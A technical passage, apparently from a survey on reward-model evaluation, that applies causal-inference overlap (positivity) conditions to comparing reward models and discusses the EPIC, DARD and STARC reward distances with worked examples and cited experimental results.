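Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, again distinguish structural violations (zero probability) from practical ones (positive probability, but few or no cases in the sample), as two of them had in 2010. They call structural violations a problem of identifiability, since even unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't determine the answer. Practical violations are a problem of estimability, because the answer can be determined in principle but the sample can't give a stable estimate.

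Stroke care has clear examples of structural violations. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* points out that, under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally ineligible for clot-dissolving drugs. A bigger registry would only add more untreated late arrivals. If no 55-year-old in a registry happened to get a drug that 54- and 56-year-olds did get, the violation is practical, and more patients would probably fix it.

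For reward models, suppose $\mathcal{D}$ consists of logged responses from a system that cut every answer off at 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while the new policy may write up to 2,000. Answers longer than 500 tokens have probability zero under $\mathcal{D}$, which is a structural violation. The rare response $x$ is a practical violation, because no sample of 1,000 draws can give the right answer. Most samples of that size miss $x$, and the estimated distance is then exactly zero. When a sample does include $x$, the estimated mean difference is at least 0.001, which is ten times the true value.

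The estimated standard error is also zero whenever the sample misses $x$, so the two models seem to agree perfectly and the estimate seems precise. Porter (2011), in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, warns of the same problem in medical data, where poor overlap can bias an estimate without widening its error bars. It takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of sampling $x$ at least once.

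No one can tell from the data alone which kind of violation has occurred. Zivich and colleagues give an invented sample in which all 15 people with a certain combination of characteristics took the treatment. In one possible source population, such people always take it. In another, 1% of them don't. Zivich and colleagues call the sample "unlucky" in the second case, but 15 such people would all be treated 86% of the time. To tell which population the sample came from, we would have to know how treatment was decided. Reward-model developers are better placed than epidemiologists to find this out, because they often built $\mathcal{D}$ themselves and can look up the length limit.

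Some cases fall between the two. Doctors don't knowingly give penicillin to patients who are allergic to it, but they sometimes do so by mistake, so the probability isn't quite zero. Zivich and colleagues still regard this as a structural violation. We need medical knowledge to judge whether the mistakes are common enough to learn from, or whether the question is worth asking.

Redefining the question, for instance by excluding the uncovered group, works for both kinds of violation. More data, or a statistical model that fills gaps from neighbouring cases, helps only with practical violations. For people like the 15 in the earlier example, all of whom were treated, a logistic regression that treats the two characteristics as acting separately estimates that about 6% go untreated. That removes the division by zero, but if the true figure is 1%, the estimate is six times too high. A more flexible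 method need not do better. Zivich and colleagues found that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, avoided an estimate of zero when each final group had to hold at least ten people but could return zero when the minimum was five.

If the violation is structural, the model's estimate for the missing group depends entirely on assumptions, as in the registry with no treated patients over 80. Porter calls such extrapolation "particularly dangerous". A reward model trained only on answers under 500 tokens also extrapolates whenever it scores a longer one.

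### What strict overlap implies

Porter notes that chance gaps are common even in fairly large samples when the treatment has many levels or the patients have many recorded characteristics. Both conditions hold for text. D'Amour and colleagues explain why having many characteristics is a problem even with unlimited data.

The propensity score $p$ is here the chance that a pair came from the policy rather than from $\mathcal{D}$. Population overlap requires only $0 < p < 1$, while strict overlap requires $\eta \le p \le 1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta > 0$, which limits the density ratio in both directions. Population overlap is enough to identify an average effect, but without strict overlap or further assumptions about the data, no estimator can guarantee the usual rate at which error shrinks as the sample grows.

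Strict overlap applies to each pair separately, but it also limits how different the two distributions can be as a whole. The best possible classifier for guessing which distribution a pair came from always picks the likelier one, so it is right with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. Strict overlap keeps both at or below $1-\eta$, so with $\eta = 0.1$, no classifier can be right more than 90% of the time.

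High classifier accuracy proves that overlap is poor, but modest accuracy is little evidence that overlap is good. In the rare-action example, $K$ is 5,000, yet the best classifier is right only 75% of the time because the policy and $\mathcal{D}$ behave alike whenever $x$ doesn't occur.

Strict overlap also caps the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the pairs that the policy visits. With equal numbers from each source, the cap is

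$$\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi \,\|\, \mathcal{D}) \;\le\; (1-2\eta)\left|\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right|$$

Suppose training has moved a policy 10 nats from $\mathcal{D}$ (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). Then $\eta$ can be at most about $4.5\times10^{-5}$, and the largest density ratio must be at least 22,000. KL divergence is the average log density ratio, which can't exceed the maximum, so this simpler argument gives nearly the same bound, $K \ge e^{10}$. Using the average-case coefficient $C$ doesn't avoid the problem, because $C$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, here about 148. The true coefficients can be much larger than these minimums. For example, the rare-action policy is 3.9 nats from $\mathcal{D}$, which guarantees only that $K$ is at least 50, but the true value is about 100 times larger.

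If we describe each pair by a list of features, such as a response's length, its tone and whether it contains code, the chain rule for KL divergence makes the total divergence the sum of what each feature adds to the ones before it. A fixed cap on the total therefore allows a smaller average contribution as the dimension, or number of features, grows. If the cap is 10 nats, 100 features can contribute at most 0.1 nats each on average, but 10,000 features can contribute at most 0.001.

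The main theorem turns this into a limit on averages. For $p$ features, with $\mu_k$ and $\mu'_k$ the means of feature $k$ under the two distributions,

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}|\mu_k-\mu'_k| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{p}}\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4}$$

From here on, $p$ is the number of features. Here $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction in which they vary most, under whichever distribution makes it smaller. Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and the features are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, so that $\lambda = 1$. Then the means of 100 features can differ between the two distributions by at most 0.27 standard deviations on average, and the means of 10,000 features by at most 0.027.

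The limit need not tighten as features are added if those features are correlated. Word count, sentence count and reading time rise together, so a policy that writes longer answers shifts all three through a single change. If all $p$ features move in step, $\lambda$ equals $p$ and the limit stays at 2.7 standard deviations for any $p$. The limit is therefore tight for policies that differ from $\mathcal{D}$ in many small, unrelated ways.

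Comparing rewards requires only the upper limit on the density ratio. Dropping the lower limit loosens the caps but doesn't remove them. With $\eta = 0.1$, the cap on classifier accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, and the cap for features that move together rises from 2.7 standard deviations to 2.8.

### Small shifts over a long response

Small shifts are easy to produce in text. A response can be modeled as 500 separate choices between two words. At each choice, each word has a 50% chance under $\mathcal{D}$, while the first word has a 60% chance under the trained policy.

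| | One choice | 500 choices |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.02 | 10 |
| Best classifier's accuracy | 55% | about 99% |
| $C$ | 1.02 | about 18,000 |
| $K$ | 1.2 | about $4\times10^{39}$ |

Each choice changes only slightly, but a typical response from the policy uses the first word about 300 times, and only about one response in 200,000 from $\mathcal{D}$ uses it that often. Tokens in a real model depend on one another, so the sums would differ, but log-ratios still add up along a response in the same way.

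Ghosh and Cruz Cortés (2018), in *A Gaussian process framework for overlap and causal effect estimation*, take the number of measurements to infinity. They model a patient's characteristics as a Gaussian process, a random curve whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A classical theorem about such processes then rules out partial overlap. Either the treated and untreated distributions agree on which events have zero probability, or some event has probability one under one distribution and zero under the other. Text isn't Gaussian, but the word-choice example gives the same result. In an infinitely long response, the share of first words would be exactly 50% under $\mathcal{D}$ and 60% under the policy, so the two would have no responses in common, although every finite response is possible under both.

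### Formal and practical support in language models

The infinite case is a fair guide to how language models behave in practice. A model samples each token from a softmax, which exponentiates every token's score and divides by the total. Exponentials are never zero, so every token has positive probability at every step, and so does any finite text, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If $\mathcal{D}$ comes from one such model and the target policy is another with the same vocabulary and prompts, positivity holds. If response length is also limited, $K$ is finite.

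None of this helps when drawing a sample. If a model gives each of 20 successive tokens a 1% chance, the whole phrase has a probability of $10^{-40}$, and no sample of realistic size will contain it. This is formally a practical violation because the probability isn't zero, but collecting more responses won't fix it, just as it wouldn't fix a structural violation. The penicillin case is similar, except that prescribing errors are far more common than this phrase.

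Even the softmax's formal guarantee that every response has nonzero probability is easy to lose. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens at each step and set the probability of the rest to zero, which makes some responses impossible. Length limits and filters on the logged data also exclude some responses. The guarantee covers only responses, not the prompts, which users write. The logs of an English-only product contain no questions in Portuguese, even if the model could have answered them.

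### Overlap in a summary

Whole texts will almost never overlap well, so a usable condition has to ask for less. Suppose the difference between two reward models, $\Delta$, depends on a prompt and response only through a short list of features $z$. Then the gap in the policy's mean score is an average over $z$ alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\Delta] = \sum_z d_\pi(z)\,\Delta(z)$$

The relevant density ratio is now $d_\pi(z)/\mathcal{D}(z)$, which can't exceed $K$ and is often far smaller. In the word-choice example, if both reward models depend only on the first five choices, the largest ratio falls from $4\times10^{39}$ to about 2.5.

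The summary has to contain what the rewards depend on. D'Amour and colleagues also discuss balancing scores, which are summaries that capture every way the two groups differ. Overlap in a balancing score implies overlap in the full data. The number of first words is a balancing score for the 500 choices, since it determines the density ratio exactly, and its largest ratio is still $4\times10^{39}$. A balancing score therefore reduces the number of dimensions to check but does not improve overlap. A prognostic score, which captures everything the outcome depends on, can weaken the overlap requirement, and $z$ is the prognostic score here. At the extreme, an analyst willing to assume that a drug has the same effect on everyone needs overlap only in some part of the population. The corresponding assumption for reward models is that they differ by the same amount everywhere.

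Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply the idea to training overlap. Ordinary positivity would require every possible prompt and pair of responses to have some chance of reaching a labeller, and a real dataset contains a tiny fraction of them, often with one label each. They replace it with two conditions. Latent sufficiency means that the reward depends on the text only through certain features: those of the prompt, $Z^X$, such as its topic, and those of the response in context, $Z^T$, such as its accuracy. Latent positivity means that every combination of the features can appear in the data:

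$$0 < \Pr\big(Z^X = z^X,\ Z^T = z,\ Z'^T = z'\big) < 1 \quad \text{for all } z^X, z, z'$$

where $Z'^T$ describes the competing response. If both conditions hold, if each recorded label is the one the labeller would give to that comparison, and if no hidden factor influences both who labels a text and what they prefer, then labels on old texts determine the expected preference for a new comparison with the same features.

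### Features that travel together

Some combinations of features are possible but rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention that questions about work tend to get formal answers, and that complete answers are rarely short. If formality and topic always went together, no amount of labelling could show which of the two people liked.

They tested a milder version on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined a true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label 15,000 comparisons for each training set. The sets differed in how strongly the gap in truthfulness between the two responses correlated with the gap in instruction-following. They then tested the reward models on unseen comparisons of the same kind, and on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed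 instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same kind | Accuracy, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are harder even with no correlation in training, perhaps because the two qualities partly cancel and leave the responses nearly tied. The further drop from 64.5% to 57.8% comes from poor overlap and barely shows up on the ordinary test set. The correlation between the two qualities is 0.63 in the full dataset, so the third row is close to what a developer would get by default. Only conflicting pairs show how people trade the two qualities off. If the gaps follow a bell-shaped distribution, these pairs make up half of the data at zero correlation and 14% at a correlation of 0.9.

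A distance between reward models has the same limitation. Suppose one model scores only truthfulness and another only instruction-following. If their scores have a correlation of 0.9 under $\mathcal{D}$, their Pearson distance is 0.22, but it rises to 0.95 on data like the conflicting pairs, where the correlation is −0.8.

A further experiment separates practical from structural violations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used comparisons in which labellers judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, with synthetic labels for the combinations that the original data lacked. They varied how often the labeller's aim matched the type of prompt, then tested on mismatched cases, such as a harmful prompt judged for helpfulness. A model whose training discouraged it from encoding the prompt type did better than a plain reward model when mismatched cases were rare in the training data, but not when they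 were absent. When 10% of the training data was mismatched, it got 58.9% of the test cases right, compared with 55.9% for the plain model. When none was mismatched, it got 53.5% right, compared with 54.9%.

### When the summary leaves something out

A summary buys overlap with the assumption that it omits nothing the reward depends on. Suppose an analyst summarises responses by topic and length, and the policy matches $\mathcal{D}$ perfectly on both. The density ratio in the summary is 1 everywhere. But the two reward models differ by 1 on any response with an invented citation, and agree otherwise. Such citations appear in 1% of responses under $\mathcal{D}$ and 40% under the policy, at every topic and length. The estimated gap is 0.01 and the true gap is 0.40. In general the error is

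$$\sum_z d_\pi(z)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\Delta \mid z] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\Delta \mid z]\Big)$$

which is zero if $z$ determines $\Delta$. No check of overlap in topic and length could reveal the problem, because the overlap there really is perfect.

Features of the prompt are easy to omit because a purely additive effect of the prompt cancels out of every comparison. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that this effect is rarely purely additive. For example, people want a summary to be more concise than a short story, so a reward model that learned about conciseness from summaries alone would penalize good stories for their length.

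Adding features makes it less likely that a relevant one is left out, but it worsens overlap. D'Amour and colleagues describe this tension in medical studies, where recording more about each patient makes hidden differences less likely but makes it easier to predict who got the treatment. In the word-choice example, the largest ratio is 2.5 when the summary covers the first five choices and about 9,100 when it covers the first 50.

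Comparing two known reward models is easier because their features can be inspected. The models in the UltraFeedback experiment compute each score as a linear function of 64 internal numbers, so 128 numbers are a sufficient summary for two such models by construction. An analyst can record these numbers for every sample, although $\mathcal{D}$ may still cover the 128-dimensional space badly. No such list exists for the reward that people actually have in mind. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a learned summary may omit something that matters or include something that only correlates with it, such as length, and suggest asking labellers to explain their choices.

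## Choosing the distance

The choice of distance determines which inputs the reward models have to score, and so where they need training overlap. EPIC, for example, compares the two models on samples from $\mathcal{D}$, but to remove shaping it also scores many transitions that are not in $\mathcal{D}$.

### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC removes shaping by subtracting the average reward for leaving a state. It computes that average over next states drawn independently of the current state and action. On a 10-by-10 grid where each action leads to one particular square, drawing the next square uniformly gives an impossible transition 99 times out of 100. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Real robot data contain nothing similar, so a learned model's score for that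 transition is close to arbitrary.

To see what these scores do to the distance, suppose a learned model $\hat R$ matches the true reward $R$ on every possible transition and is wrong by $e(s,a,s')$ on impossible ones. Let $b(s) = \mathbb{E}[e(s,A,S')]$ be the average error over EPIC's queries from state $s$. For any possible transition,

$$C(\hat R)(s,a,s') - C(R)(s,a,s') = \gamma\,b(s') - b(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[b(S)]$$

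The right-hand side is potential shaping plus a constant, so the step that should remove shaping has added shaping instead. The erroneous rewards increase the distance even though no policy in this environment can collect them. Perfect evaluation overlap doesn't prevent this, because the errors enter the canonicalised values of transitions that $\mathcal{D}$ covers.

### DARD

Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment, $T$, to draw realistic next states. Its canonicalisation is

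$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

where $A$ comes from a distribution over actions, $S'$ is a state that $T$ predicts after $s$, and $S''$ is a state that $T$ predicts after $s'$. DARD then takes the Pearson distance between the two results, as EPIC does.

| Term | Transitions it queries | What it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| $R(s,a,s')$ | The transition itself | Nothing; this is the reward to be compared |
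| $-R(s,A,S')$ | Realistic moves out of $s$ | The potential of $s$ |
| $\gamma R(s',A,S'')$ | Realistic moves out of $s'$ | The potential of $s'$ |
| $-\gamma R(S',A,S'')$ | Jumps from a successor of $s$ to a successor of $s'$ | The potentials of $S'$ and $S''$, which the two averages above introduce |

The last term can still include impossible transitions. Suppose an agent in a corridor moves from square 5 to square 6. Square 4 is a possible successor of square 5, and square 7 is a possible successor of square 6, so DARD may evaluate the reward for jumping from 4 to 7. Drawing a realistic successor of $S'$ instead would avoid the jump, but the potentials would no longer cancel. Still, a three-square jump is much closer to the training data than a jump across the whole grid.

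Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal while other balls move about at random. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They measured the distance from the true reward to five others:

- Shaped is the true reward plus shaping based on the distance to the goal.
- Feasibility equals Shaped on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones.
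- Regress is a network fitted to Shaped on transitions from the environment.
- Regress OOD (out of distribution) is a network fitted to Shaped on shuffled actions and next states, so that its training inputs match EPIC's queries.
- Preferences is a network fitted to synthetic comparisons between runs.

They also trained a policy on each reward and recorded its return under the true reward. The figures below are averages over five random seeds, with distances computed on transitions from a policy that acts at random.

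| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regress OOD | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regress | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

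Regress and Regress OOD have the same target and kind of network, and differ only in their training inputs. In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on them are equally good, yet the EPIC distance is 48 times larger for Regress. The Feasibility row shows why. Its EPIC distance of 0.642 equals the Pearson distance without canonicalisation, because the noise averages to about zero and leaves the shaping in place.

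Wulfe and colleagues chose the inputs for Bouncing Balls to expose the problem. One input is the squared distance between $s$ and $s'$, which becomes huge when an agent teleports. In Reacher, the networks take the plain state, action and next state, and the EPIC distance is about seven times larger for Regress than for Regress OOD. EPIC also places Preferences slightly closer to the true reward than Regress, although the policy trained on Preferences is far worse. The gap of 0.017 is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the order could be chance, but EPIC clearly fails to separate the two. DARD ranks them correctly, with a gap of nearly five standard errors.

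DARD distances depend heavily on $\mathcal{D}$. On transitions from an expert policy in Reacher, the DARD distance for Preferences is 0.251, four times the figure in the table. A DARD distance is therefore only comparable with others computed on the same transitions.

### Where DARD fails

Yu and colleagues describe DARD as more predictive and accurate than EPIC. That description holds for Bouncing Balls and Reacher, but not for the maze that Gleave and colleagues used. There, a reward learned by regression had a DARD distance of 0.195 from the true reward and an EPIC distance of 0.015. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer, the DARD distance fell to 0.016 and the EPIC distance to 0.006.

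DARD compares each transition with its neighbours, and in a short time step the agent barely moves, so neighbouring rewards are almost equal. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across the whole maze but only 0.01 among neighbouring transitions, and a learned model adds independent errors of 0.01. After subtracting local averages, half of the model's remaining variance is error and the Pearson distance is 0.38, compared with about 0.005 after subtracting an average over the whole maze.

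An inaccurate transition model can also make different rewards look the same. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model trained on so few collisions that it never predicts one. Two rewards that differ only on collisions may then have a DARD distance of zero, unless $\mathcal{D}$ contains collisions. They found a milder effect in Reacher, where a learned transition model tended to place the arm's tip too far from the target. This moved the predicted states away from the edge of the target zone, where the rewards differed most, and the DARD distance for Regress on expert transitions fell from 0.184 to 0.143.

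*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) changes the canonicalisation again to try to handle samples that contain few of the possible transitions, but it keeps the Pearson distance.

### When the dynamics may change

Gleave and colleagues query impossible transitions on purpose, because a transition that is impossible during training may be possible at deployment. They illustrate this with two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a 3-by-3 grid. Both have the same best policy if every move succeeds, but if the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff incurs a penalty of 1 to walk along another row, away from squares with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, but a test that trained policies on a grid without slipping could find no difference.

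They also moved the wall in their maze and trained new policies on rewards learned before the move. Policies trained on two rewards with EPIC distances below 0.07 from the true reward had returns of −6.3 and −5.0, close to the −6.6 from training on the true reward itself. Policies trained on two rewards with distances above 0.5 had returns of −22.7 and −29.0. This maze suits EPIC, though, because, as Wulfe and colleagues point out, its true reward ignores the next state. The learned models mostly ignore it too, so impossible next states do little harm.

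EPIC's large distance for Regress would be a useful warning if agents could teleport at deployment, because a policy could then exploit the arbitrary scores. But a moved wall or a slippery floor makes only a few more nearby transitions possible, and most of the transitions EPIC queries remain impossible in any plausible deployment. An analyst who can list the likely changes can build a transition model for each, compute DARD with each model and report the largest distance. EPIC's wide queries make more sense for handwritten rewards such as Path and Cliff, because their formulas are equally valid for possible and impossible transitions.

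### STARC

EPIC and DARD can both give a nonzero distance between rewards that order all policies identically. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 2 for reaching the first state and 0 for the second has the same average as a reward of 1 for reaching either, so switching between them doesn't change any policy's expected return. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of change S′-redistribution. It includes any change to the rewards of impossible transitions, since these don't affect the average. The paper builds on an earlier proof by Skalse and Abate that, in a given environment, two rewards order all policies identically if and only if they differ only by shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling.

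A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metric has three steps:

1. Canonicalise each reward with a linear function $c$ that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Normalise by dividing $c(R)$ by its size, as measured by a norm $n$. (A reward that is zero after canonicalisation stays zero.)
3. Measure the distance between the two results with a metric $m$, which can be another norm.

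Their practical choice for $c$ is value-adjusted levelling (VAL):

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim T(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, using the same fixed reference policy $\pi$ for both rewards. The formula gives the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is to take that action once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. In the two-state example, with a reference policy that moves at random, the original and shaped rewards both become −0.5 for transitions into A and 0.5 for transitions into B, as they did under EPIC.

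VAL uses rewards only for possible transitions, but it needs them along whole runs of the reference policy. If that policy acts at random, a reward model trained only on competent behaviour may be unreliable on those runs. A reference policy closer to the training data would reduce this problem.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric $d$ bounds regret from both sides. Let $\mathrm{Reg}$ be the most that $R_1$ can lose when someone replaces one policy with another that $R_2$ scores at least as highly, and let $\mathrm{Range}$ be the gap between the best and worst returns under $R_1$. If $\mathrm{Range}$ is positive, there are positive constants $L$ and $U$ such that

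$$L\,d(R_1,R_2) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Reg}}{\mathrm{Range}} \;\le\; U\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

The upper bound covers any pair of policies, including half-trained ones. The lower bound means that a large distance always reflects some possible harm. No distance can bound regret from below in every environment, but a STARC metric only has to do so in the one environment it is defined for. For instance, in the earlier case of a random next state, the STARC distance between any two rewards that depend only on that state is zero.

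Any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. However, the proof shows only that $L$ and $U$ exist, and both depend on the environment, so we can't infer how much regret to expect from a STARC distance of 0.1 alone.

### Its criticism of EPIC and DARD

Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC has neither bound in this form. EPIC's regret bound includes the size of the reward, $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$, which can be large even when the policy has little influence on the return. For example, suppose two rewards share a term that is ±1 depending on a coin toss the agent can't affect. Each also has a term with a standard deviation of 0.01 that depends on the agent's actions and has opposite signs in the two rewards. The two rewards rank every pair of policies in opposite orders, but their correlation is 0.9998 and their EPIC distance is 0.01.

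The opposite error is also possible. Suppose one reward gives 1 when the agent takes a certain action in a certain state and stays there, and 0.1 when the same action moves it to a particular other state. A second reward swaps those two numbers, and both give zero for everything else. Both rewards favour taking that action in that state as often as possible, so they order policies identically in any environment, but the EPIC distance between them is positive.

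DARD has no proven regret bound. Its last term depends jointly on $s$ and $s'$, which shaping never does, so the canonicalised reward may not order policies as the original did. Skalse and colleagues also construct a three-state loop in which two rewards differ only on impossible transitions but still have a positive DARD distance. This requires a $\mathcal{D}$ that includes impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues sampled $\mathcal{D}$ from the environment, and in this loop DARD would then query only possible transitions. In other environments it can still query impossible ones, as in the corridor example.

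Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric that used VAL and the same kind of norm. In these environments each action leads to only about 5 of the 32 states, so uniform weights put most of the comparison on transitions that practically never happen. Weighting transitions by their probability raised EPIC's correlation to 0.823 and DARD's to 0.831, so more than half of STARC's lead came from ignoring such transitions. The rewards were random tables of numbers, so the experiment didn't test how the distances cope with learned models that score unfamiliar inputs badly.

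### The overlap condition inside the norm

The STARC theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and that some policy can reach every state (an analyst can delete the unreachable ones). They mention no coverage distribution, but a coverage requirement enters through the norm. A natural way to measure the size of a reward from samples is the root mean square under $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\lVert R\rVert_{\mathcal{D}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[R(s,a,s')^2\big]}$$

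By definition, a norm is zero only for the reward that is zero everywhere. If $\mathcal{D}$ gives no weight to some transition, this formula is also zero for a reward that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so it is not a norm on the set of all rewards.

STARC requires a norm only on canonicalised rewards, which makes the condition slightly weaker. After VAL canonicalisation, the reward for a given state and action is the same for every next state, so giving impossible transitions zero weight does no harm. Giving a single action zero weight can also be harmless. The canonicalised rewards are advantages, which average to zero in each state under the reference policy. If that policy gives every action a positive probability, the advantage of the omitted action can be calculated from the others.

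The guarantee fails if $\mathcal{D}$ gives zero weight to a whole state. Suppose that in state $s$ both actions lead to the same place, $R_1$ gives 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and $R_2$ does the opposite, but the rewards agree everywhere else. With a random reference policy, $s$ has the same value under both rewards, so the disagreement doesn't affect the canonicalised values of other states. If $\mathcal{D}$ omits $s$, the measured distance is zero, although the best policy for $R_2$ loses 1 under $R_1$ every time it visits $s$.

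Small weights weaken the guarantee gradually. The proof bounds the gap in return by the largest difference between the normalised rewards, and for a difference $\Delta$ between two rewards,

$$\max|\Delta| \;\le\; \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert_{\mathcal{D}}}{\sqrt{\mathcal{D}_{\min}}}$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\min}$ is the smallest weight on any transition. If that weight is 0.0001, the factor is 100. This is also the largest $C$ that any policy could have, since a policy might do nothing but make the rarest transition. STARC thus makes a claim about every policy and pays the all-policy price in coverage.

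In continuous environments there is no smallest weight, and the theorems don't apply. Skalse and colleagues still estimated a STARC distance in Reacher by sampling. Their estimate was 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, where the correct distance is 0, and 1.71 between the true reward and its negative, where the correct distance is 2. The estimates put the five rewards in the expected order, but the 0.90 did not show that the shaped copy was equivalent to the true reward.

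### High correlation, opposite preferences

Good overlap limits how much an average difference can grow when we move from $\mathcal{D}$ to a policy, but it doesn't do the same for a correlation. Suppose four states are equally likely under $\mathcal{D}$, and a trained policy visits only the last two, equally often.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
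| Score from model 2 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| Weight under $\mathcal{D}$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weight under the policy | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The policy visits each of its states twice as often as $\mathcal{D}$ does, so $K$ is 2, which is excellent overlap.

| | Under $\mathcal{D}$ | Under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.991 | −1 |
| Pearson distance | 0.067 | 1 |
| Root-mean-square difference | 0.71 | 1 |

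The root-mean-square difference can grow by a factor of at most $\sqrt K$, here 1.41, because the policy gives each squared difference at most $K$ times its weight under $\mathcal{D}$. A correlation also divides by the spread of the scores, which can become arbitrarily small under the policy. Under $\mathcal{D}$ the scores have a variance of 27.7, nearly all of it from the gap between the bad states and the good ones. The variance among the good states is only 0.25, and the models disagree about all of that variation.

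No formula based on $K$ and the Pearson distance can rule this out. Replacing 10 and 11 with 100 and 101 lowers the Pearson distance under $\mathcal{D}$ to 0.007, but $K$ is still 2 and the correlation under the policy is still −1. A STARC metric that normalises and measures with root-mean-square norms doesn't help, because it behaves like a Pearson distance.

The high correlation reflects real agreement that states 3 and 4 are far better than the others, and someone who trusted the wrong model would lose 1 point out of a possible 11. But training tends to move a policy towards high scores and away from the easy comparisons that made the correlation high. A developer who uses the models to choose between two well-trained policies is therefore relying on the comparisons on which the models disagree.

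### Which distance to use

When there is only one step, as when a language model answers a prompt, there is no next state to get wrong, and canonicalisation reduces to subtracting each prompt's average score over some set of responses. Taken literally, EPIC would draw those responses without regard to the prompt, so a cake recipe might be scored as an answer to a tax question. Averaging over responses written for the prompt removes the prompt's offset equally well.

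Centring also tightens the earlier bound. If prompts are equally common under $\mathcal{D}$ and the policy, and the difference $\Delta$ averages zero over each prompt's responses in $\mathcal{D}$, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\Delta]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[(w-1)\Delta]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{C^2-1}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\Delta^2]}$$

For a lightly trained policy with $C = 1.02$, the factor in front falls from 1.02 to 0.2. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) analyzes learning from such data and has an error term of the same form, with the square root of a coverage coefficient minus one.

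| Situation | Distance | What the reward models must score reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Known, stable dynamics | STARC with VAL; DARD if neighbouring transitions have clearly different rewards | Runs of the reference policy for VAL; single moves and short jumps for DARD |
| Dynamics that may change in foreseeable ways | The same distance, computed once for each plausible version | The same inputs in every version |
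| Dynamics that may change in unknown ways | EPIC | Transitions between arbitrary pairs of states |
| One-step problems | Pearson distance after subtracting each prompt's average score | Ordinary responses to each prompt |

Whichever distance an analyst picks, they should also report an unnormalised difference, such as the root-mean-square difference after canonicalisation. A raw difference can mislead on its own because it depends on scale. Skalse (2025), in *STARC*, a summary of the earlier paper, points out that a tiny reward and its negative are close together but order policies in reverse. To avoid this problem, the analyst can put both models on a common scale once, under $\mathcal{D}$, and keep that scale when moving to the policy. In the four-state example, the correlation is 0.991, but the typical difference is 0.71 and the gap between the two best states is 1 point, so the models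 may not agree on which of those states is better.

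## Choosing the coverage distribution: uniform, on-policy or mixture

Whichever distance an analyst picks, they must also choose the coverage distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that it averages over. A uniform $\mathcal{D}$ gives every transition the same weight. An on-policy $\mathcal{D}$ contains the transitions that one policy generates, and a mixture pools transitions from several policies in fixed proportions.

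### Uniform coverage

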